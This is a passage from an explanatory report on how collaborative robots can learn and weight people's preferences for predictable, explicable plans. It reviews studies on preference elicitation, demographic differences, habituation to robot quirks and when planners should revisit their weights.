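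In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that had to learn the effect of context on their own, although simulated users in one experiment first answered 100 questions about context. In an in-person study, 12 participants were able to teach a robot using the method, and they differed in how they wanted context to matter. A factory system could similarly learn once which situations make an unforeseen action troublesome, then ask each worker a few questions about how much she minds.

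In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), people say what they want in ordinary language. One AI model describes the scene from the robot's camera, a second turns the person's request into a rule, and a third turns the rules that apply into four weights between 0 and 1. The weights control how strongly the robot's plan favours a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

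They tested this on a real robot in three places, with five runs for each setting. The table shows the effect of asking the robot to stay as far from people as possible.

| Place | Average distance from the person, before and after | Average speed, before and after | Path length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 m, 1.25 m | 0.23 m/s, 0.17 m/s | 2.82 m, 2.66 m |
| Kitchen | 1.42 m, 2.01 m | 0.24 m/s, 0.09 m/s | 3.26 m, 3.88 m |
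| Supermarket | 0.94 m, 1.23 m | 0.20 m/s, 0.12 m/s | 2.31 m, 3.28 m |

The robot did as requested, but in the kitchen its speed also fell by more than half. Someone who asks for more space hasn't said how much delay she would accept. The language model supplies that number, so a designer would still need to show her the result and ask whether the extra space was worth the delay.

In the user study, 24 people rated how well the system had understood their requests, and they gave the better language model's rules 6.35 out of 7 for interpretability. Sethuraman and colleagues didn't run the resulting weights on the robot in that study, so the participants didn't see the results of their requests.

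The system is also too slow to react to somebody who has just walked up. It took about 9.6 seconds on average to describe the scene and another 3.3 to set the weights. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 20 metres in that time. The researchers used language models that are now out of date, and newer ones may be faster. At the measured speed, this approach suits slow changes, such as moving from an office to a kitchen, better than changes in what a worker is about to do.

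### One set of weights for everyone?

When people disagree, a weight learned from their pooled answers may suit none of them. Suppose half the workers in a factory have a w_p of 0 and the other half have a w_p of 10. Asked to choose between plans B and C, about half will choose each. If the designer fits the logistic model to all their answers together, the estimated w_p will be 5, the value at which B and C are equally good.

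The cautious and less cautious commanders in the MEGA study may be a real example of such a split. The distribution of their requests for explanations seemed to have two peaks, and Chakraborti and colleagues concluded that a robot should learn the trade-off between explicable plans and explanations with each person. However, two peaks among 27 people could be due to chance, and the requests may partly reflect how willing people were to risk their points.

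Disagreement matters less if the planner can find a plan that suits both groups. Plan D from the earlier example is half a minute worse than B for workers with a w_p of 0, but better by the equivalent of 3.5 minutes for those with a w_p of 10. A robot that can't tell who is at the bench could reasonably use D.

*The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements* (Hostettler, 2024) tested whether a worker's preferences can be guessed from her age or gender. In an online study, 930 people chose between two videos for each of five features of an industrial arm's movement. In every demographic group, most people preferred the arm to approach from the side, use a large range of movement, rotate in a conventional way and move smoothly.

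The majority preference differed between groups only for fast versus slow movement. About 57 percent of men preferred the fast arm and about 57 percent of women the slow one. People aged 30 or under also leaned towards fast movement, and older people towards slow. A robot that set its speed by gender would get it wrong for more than two in five people. Together, the six demographic characteristics explained less than 5 percent of the variation in speed preferences. Hostettler tested movement, not the order of tasks, but the results give little reason to expect that demographics would predict w_p.

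A designer could instead group people by the choices they make. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a few groups, each with a model of its members' preferences. Their program assigns each user to the group whose model best explains her choices, updates the models and repeats both steps. Each user's choices also have a small effect on the other groups' models, which keeps a small group's model from depending too much on a few choices.

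They compared this with one shared model and with a separate model for each user. The 30 users each labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. With three or five groups, the robots' behaviour suited users better than with any alternative, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 percent. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted up to 28 percent of the labels. The shared model tended to neglect minority preferences, and the individual models had too little data.

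But the users were computer programs that judged simulated walking robots by a formula, and people may not fall into such tidy groups. Fifty labels is also a lot to ask of a new worker. Once the groups exist, however, placing someone in one could take far fewer questions. In the example with B and C, two answers can be enough if the designer already knows that workers have a w_p of either 0 or 10.

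Grouping users may also have practical benefits. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier studies in which robots that adapted to groups of users made assembly work more efficient. It also cites evidence that people value control over how a robot helps them, so a worker should be able to change the group the robot has put her in.

### What a choice can hide

A person's choice between two plans doesn't show why they made it. Someone may choose C because it is easier to foresee, or because the robot stays on the far side of the bench. If the learning program includes only plan cost, θ and β, it will raise w_p in both cases, as if predictability were the reason.

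People may choose whatever looks neater. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between clips of a robot at work. In some comparisons, most chose the clip in which the robot did worse at its task, because the better performance looked clumsy or indirect. The choices alone don't show whether this was a reasonable preference for explicable movement or just a matter of taste.

The scores can also reflect what people prefer rather than what they expect. To build the expected model for the car, Kulkarni and colleagues asked drivers what it "should" do, such as whether it should always keep to the centre of its lane. Drivers could have taken "should" to mean either. In the delivery study, the robot could save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People may have marked this as inexplicable only because they thought it was a bad idea.

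If dislike has already lowered θ, learning w_e from preferences counts the dislike twice. The designer can reduce this problem by using one question to measure expectation ("What will the robot do next?") and another to measure preference ("Which of these would you rather work with?").

The car's expected model also didn't reflect disagreement among the drivers. The researchers built it from the majority answer to each question but left out two questions that had divided the drivers 11 to 9. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. The model therefore didn't cover the behaviour most likely to surprise somebody.

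A weighted sum can also misdescribe what people want. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of someone who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it could startle her. Separate weights on speed and silence cannot represent this. Similarly, a worker might tolerate an odd plan or an unpredictable one but not a plan that is both. J would need an extra term for the combination, and learning it would take more questions.

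Asking about every pair of plans would reveal such cases, but ten plans make 45 pairs. The same paper notes that this many questions can exhaust people with motor impairments, who may depend on the robot most. If only people with the time and energy take part, the weights will reflect their preferences.

People may also react to a small risk more strongly than its probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated a robot among pedestrians and compared simulated users who weighed outcomes by their actual probabilities with others who distorted those probabilities. The program learned the users' true weights better when it assumed the correct type of user. If a worker greatly fears a 1 in 50 chance that the arm will swing towards her, a standard method could mistake that fear for a general desire for predictability.

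### From the video to the job

Most of these methods ask people to judge recordings or simulations, where an unforeseen move doesn't affect them. In the experiment with tea orders, people who worked with the robot preferred the exaggerated reach, while people who only watched videos preferred the direct one. A robot using weights learned from the viewers would have moved in a way that slowed its partners down.

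Hostettler similarly limits the online results to people who observe a robot, not those who work with one. It is safer to use video choices for a first estimate, then let workers do the job with two or three of the plans before they choose again. The designer should also time the work, because a worker may like a plan that slows her down.

None of these methods includes the preferences of people who are never asked. Kim and colleagues' measure of the least satisfied 30 percent covers only users who supplied labels. In the system that takes spoken-style requests, one user's rules can change how close the robot passes to everyone. The system checks new rules only against the fixed requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions. If a user told the robot that passing close to people was fine, strangers in the supermarket would have no say about this.

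A designer could ask a sample of bystanders to make the same kind of choices and use the resulting weights wherever the robot is likely to meet bystanders. Where that isn't possible, it would be better to set a minimum distance or a limit on surprising moves that no user's preferences can override.

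## Should the weights change as people get used to the robot?

In their 2019 taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues suspected that people would need explicable plans less as they got used to a robot's quirks. They expected no such decline for predictability, because even someone who understands the robot perfectly has to coordinate with it. On this view, w_e should fall over time while w_p stays the same. They did not test this, and noted that research on interpretable behaviour had focused on one-off interactions.

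People can get used to a quirk in two ways, which call for different changes to the planner. A worker may learn that the robot always avoids certain blocks. This changes her expected model and raises the plan's θ, so the designer should retrain the labelling model. Or she may still find the plan odd but no longer stop work to look at it. The plan's θ then stays the same, but each odd action wastes less of her time, so w_e should fall. Making both changes for the same improvement would count it twice.

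### How well people learn a robot's habits

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how far people's expectations adapt. They showed 25 people videos of a robot arm reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table. The test measured explicability, because before and after this training participants picked which of three movements matched what they expected the robot to do. They picked the robot's real movement 62 percent of the time before training and 77 percent afterwards. With a less natural arm, which moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, another group improved from 34 to 48 percent.

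Accuracy with the natural arm did not improve for bottle positions that the training had left out. Longer training with the unnatural arm, using up to 29 examples, didn't help either. So people get used to a robot's quirks only partly, and mainly in situations they have seen. The training took less than an hour, and months of daily work might achieve more. Even so, a robot that repeats a few jobs can probably rely on familiarity more than one that gets a new job every day.

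The claim that predictability keeps its value seems right if it is about the weight, w_p. A worker who is used to the robot still has decisions to make, and w_p may even rise if she stops waiting to see what the arm does and starts acting on her forecasts. But familiarity can also raise β without any change to the robot's plan. In the maze experiment, for instance, people soon learned how the fixed-preference robot broke ties.

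In the pump-assembly example, the designer chose Plan 3 over Plan 1, which had a J of 662. Suppose that after a month of watching Plan 1, the worker can predict it better, and its β rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Its J falls to 632. Even if the same experience raised Plan 3's β to 0.9, its J would still be 636, so Plan 1 is now better although neither weight has changed. Plan 1 improves in this way only if the robot keeps doing the job in the same way.

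Familiarity can also make people overconfident. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand beside the real robot, as close as they could while confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After the training they stood about 19 cm closer, and half of them stood too close.

### Discounting repeated surprises

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* models the other way of getting used to a robot, in which the person stops minding. An odd plan surprises people most the first time. With each repetition, there is a chance of 1 − γ that the person ignores the oddity, so the expected surprise shrinks by a factor of γ. Over T repetitions, the total is

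S(T) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

times the surprise of the first. With γ = 0.9, ten repetitions count as 6.5 first surprises, and any number of repetitions counts as less than ten.

The model compares this with the cost of changing the workspace once. It looks for the set of changes that minimises

a · S(T) · I + b · D + k · T · c

where I is the inexplicability of the robot's most explicable plan, D is the cost of the changes, c is the plan cost, and a, b and k are weights. When there are several tasks, I and c are averages. The model discounts the person's surprise, but the robot pays its plan cost in full every time. I is e^d, where d is the cost difference in the expected model, so a fully explicable plan scores 1.

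In the paper's example, a robot waiter carries food from the kitchen to two booths. It can't pass between two tables, but the customers don't know this and wonder why it goes the long way round. The restaurant could put up barriers to show that the gap is closed. With a = 1, b = 30, k = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, the program's solution had no barriers when the robot served a customer once, and two barriers when it served the same customer up to ten times.

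For example, suppose the route is four steps longer than customers expect and each barrier costs 1. The barriers reduce I from about 55 to 1, which saves 54 on the first visit, but they add 60 to the objective. They become worthwhile on the second visit, when the total saving reaches about 102. If the route were only two steps longer, the first saving would be 6.4 and the barriers would become worthwhile only after 27 visits. If the first saving were below 6, they would never be worthwhile, because S(T) stays below 10 and the total saving would therefore stay below 60.

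The example undervalues the barriers, though, because T counts visits by only one customer. A restaurant pays for its barriers once, and every customer sees them. Without them, a hundred people who each came once would all feel the full surprise, so high turnover is a reason to change the workspace.

The researchers also tested the model on standard planning problems. In one set, the person wrongly thought the robot could pick up several blocks at once. The available changes made the robot pick up each block from the table just before stacking it. In practice, making such a change could mean telling the person about a new rule. With a = 1 and both other weights at 0.25, the averages over ten repetitions were as follows.

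| Part of the objective | No changes | With changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inexplicability | 91.9 | 14.2 |
| Cost of the changes | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plan cost | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| Total | 113.6 | 38.3 |

A change that makes the robot's own work longer can stop being worthwhile as the job is repeated more times. In one type of delivery problem, the person thought that packages could go on or off a truck wherever the driver was. The changes required the driver to get out first, which added steps to every job. For one such problem, the program made changes when there were fewer repetitions but none when there were 50. This may be because, on average for this type of problem, the reduction in inexplicability would rise only from 5.8 to 8.8 between 10 and 50 repetitions, while the extra plan cost would rise from about 3 to 16.

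No people took part in these tests, and the value of γ is an assumption.

### Why w_e should not simply fade

People get used to an oddity only by seeing it, so the same discounting doesn't justify lowering w_e a little after every job. Suppose the fastest plan's odd actions delay a worker by 9 seconds the first time, γ is 0.9, and an explicable plan takes 3 seconds longer. By the twelfth job, the discounted delay is below 3 seconds, so a planner that lowered w_e after every job would switch to the fastest plan. If it has used the explicable plan until then, the worker has never seen the odd actions and is delayed by the full 9 seconds.

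It would be better to choose the plan at the outset. If the robot uses the fastest plan from the first job, the worker never loses more than 90 seconds in total, whereas the explicable plan adds 87 seconds over 29 jobs. The fastest plan is therefore better if the robot will do 29 or more jobs with the same worker, and the explicable plan is better for fewer. A short explanation on the first day could reduce the time she loses early on.

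Teaching people to ignore odd behaviour is also risky. A supervisor who has stopped noticing pointless-looking detours may miss one caused by a failed sensor. If she has learned the reason for the usual detours, she has a better chance of spotting one caused by a fault.

### Expectations that change during a single plan

People can also revise their expectations while they watch a single job. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* calls plans that allow for this "active explicable" plans. The robot starts with a probability for each model the person might have of it, and after each action it uses Bayes' rule to estimate how those probabilities have changed. The explicability score of a plan with N actions is

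(1/N) · Σ b_t(M) · P(a_t | M)

summed over all steps t and models M. Here b_t(M) is the probability of model M at step t, and P(a_t | M) is the probability that someone with that model would expect the robot's action at that point.

For example, a robot has to fetch four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects the shortest route, which starts with D. The robot is sensitive to heat, so it fetches C first to avoid a long corridor near the fire. The supervisor can infer that the robot avoids fire. The robot's most efficient route would later cross a short passage beside the fire, which would confuse the supervisor. In the active explicable plan, the robot takes a detour around that passage too. The detour is slightly less efficient but fits what the supervisor has just learned.

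In a test of the idea, 60 people each watched one of three schedules for a taxi picking up four guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants were told it was early morning, so they expected light traffic, but traffic was heavy.

| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score | What viewers concluded about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
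| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The ordinary explicable schedule did what people expected, lost money and left them with the wrong idea about the traffic. A planner would choose the active schedule for any w_e between 50 and about 370, in units of payoff, so w_e doesn't need to be set precisely.

Viewers of the active schedule also reported a lower workload than viewers of the highest-payoff schedule (p = 0.016). The evidence that their workload was lower than that of viewers of the explicable schedule was weaker (p = 0.064). The study used only one schedule of each kind, so some other feature of the schedules could explain these results. The researchers also asked viewers about traffic after every pick-up, which may have prompted them to look for clues they would otherwise have missed.

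In a simulation of ten block-stacking problems, the observer carried its beliefs from one problem to the next. It came to favour the robot's true model, but slowly, because most actions fitted many of the 16 possible models. If people learn in the same way, it could be worth making the robot's plans somewhat less efficient in the first week to include a few actions that clearly reveal how it works, since these would make its more efficient plans explicable later.

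### Habituation over days and weeks

People seem to get over the first shock of a new robot quickly. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, eight of ten people reacted visibly to a robot arm on the first day. Five showed excitement in their body language, for about 20 minutes on average. By the second day, all of them were talking and laughing as usual. In *Relational Appliances* (2026), a talking robot face inside a refrigerator shocked or frightened many people at first, but they often felt comfortable after a few encounters. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also reports that the stress people feel when they first approach and program a robot declines.

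People can become less anxious about robots without becoming more comfortable with them. In *Say what you want, I’m not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88 each had a conversational robot at home for 48 hours. Their anxiety about robots fell by 0.55 points on a six-point scale, but their discomfort rose by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale, and they became less willing to trust a robot's advice. Results from single sessions also conflict. In the experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues, perceived safety rose from 3.91 to 4.27 out of 5 between the first and second arm motions. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), comfort stayed flat over five passes by a mobile robot. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), perceived safety fell slightly for people in one of two roles.

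Longer studies of industrial work are small. In *Analyzing psychophysical state and cognitive performance in human-robot collaboration*, Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) had 12 beginners assemble tile cutters for one four-hour shift alone and another with a robot arm. With the robot they made fewer mistakes and showed less stress, mainly early in the shift, so a one-hour trial could have exaggerated the benefit. In *Socially interactive industrial robots*, 12 volunteers worked with a robot for about three and a half hours a day for a week. They filled in questionnaires only afterwards, so the study can't show how their reactions changed from day to day.

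These studies measured stress, comfort, trust and mistakes in the work. To estimate γ, researchers would have to record how often the same odd action interrupts the same person over several weeks. They would also have to track wrong guesses about the robot's next task, and the time each one wastes, to find out whether w_p should change.

Startle needs separate treatment because it can make people move involuntarily into the robot's way. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured such reactions in 29 people and used the results to limit the robot's speed according to its distance from the person. In a small follow-up test, the limit prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. A designer shouldn't relax a limit like this just because workers say they feel calm.

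### When to review the weights

The clearest reason to review the weights is the arrival of new people, who haven't learned the robot's habits. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot in a university building for 12 days. It received 148 orders from 108 customers, so almost three quarters were first orders. The robot used typed email addresses to recognise returning customers, but this proved unreliable, and the researchers had to identify them from video afterwards. A robot that can't reliably tell regulars from newcomers should use weights that suit newcomers.

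In a factory, training new staff may be cheaper than changing the robot's plans for everyone. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) compared ordinary familiarisation with examples that keep some aspects of the motion constant while varying others. In this preliminary study, people predicted the robot's motions correctly 52.4 percent of the time after ordinary familiarisation and 70.2 percent of the time after these examples.

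A designer should also check the scores and weights after a software update, a new layout or a new type of job. Dragan and Srinivasa's results suggest that familiarity won't fully carry over to situations people haven't seen. An update that changes the order of tasks could surprise experienced workers who no longer watch the robot closely. The designer could keep the old order unless the new one saves a lot of time, and in that case announce the change.

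Other signs are a rise in wrong guesses, safety stops or investigations of puzzling actions. A change in someone's duties also matters if it alters how many of her decisions depend on the robot.

A review needn't lead to a new plan. If the worker in the pump-assembly example learns to recover from a wrong guess in 8 seconds instead of 20, w_p falls from 100 seconds to 40, and Plan 1 becomes better than Plan 3 by 2 seconds a pump. But she is used to Plan 3, and if switching caused ten extra wrong guesses, it would waste 80 seconds. The robot would have to build 40 pumps with her to make up that time.
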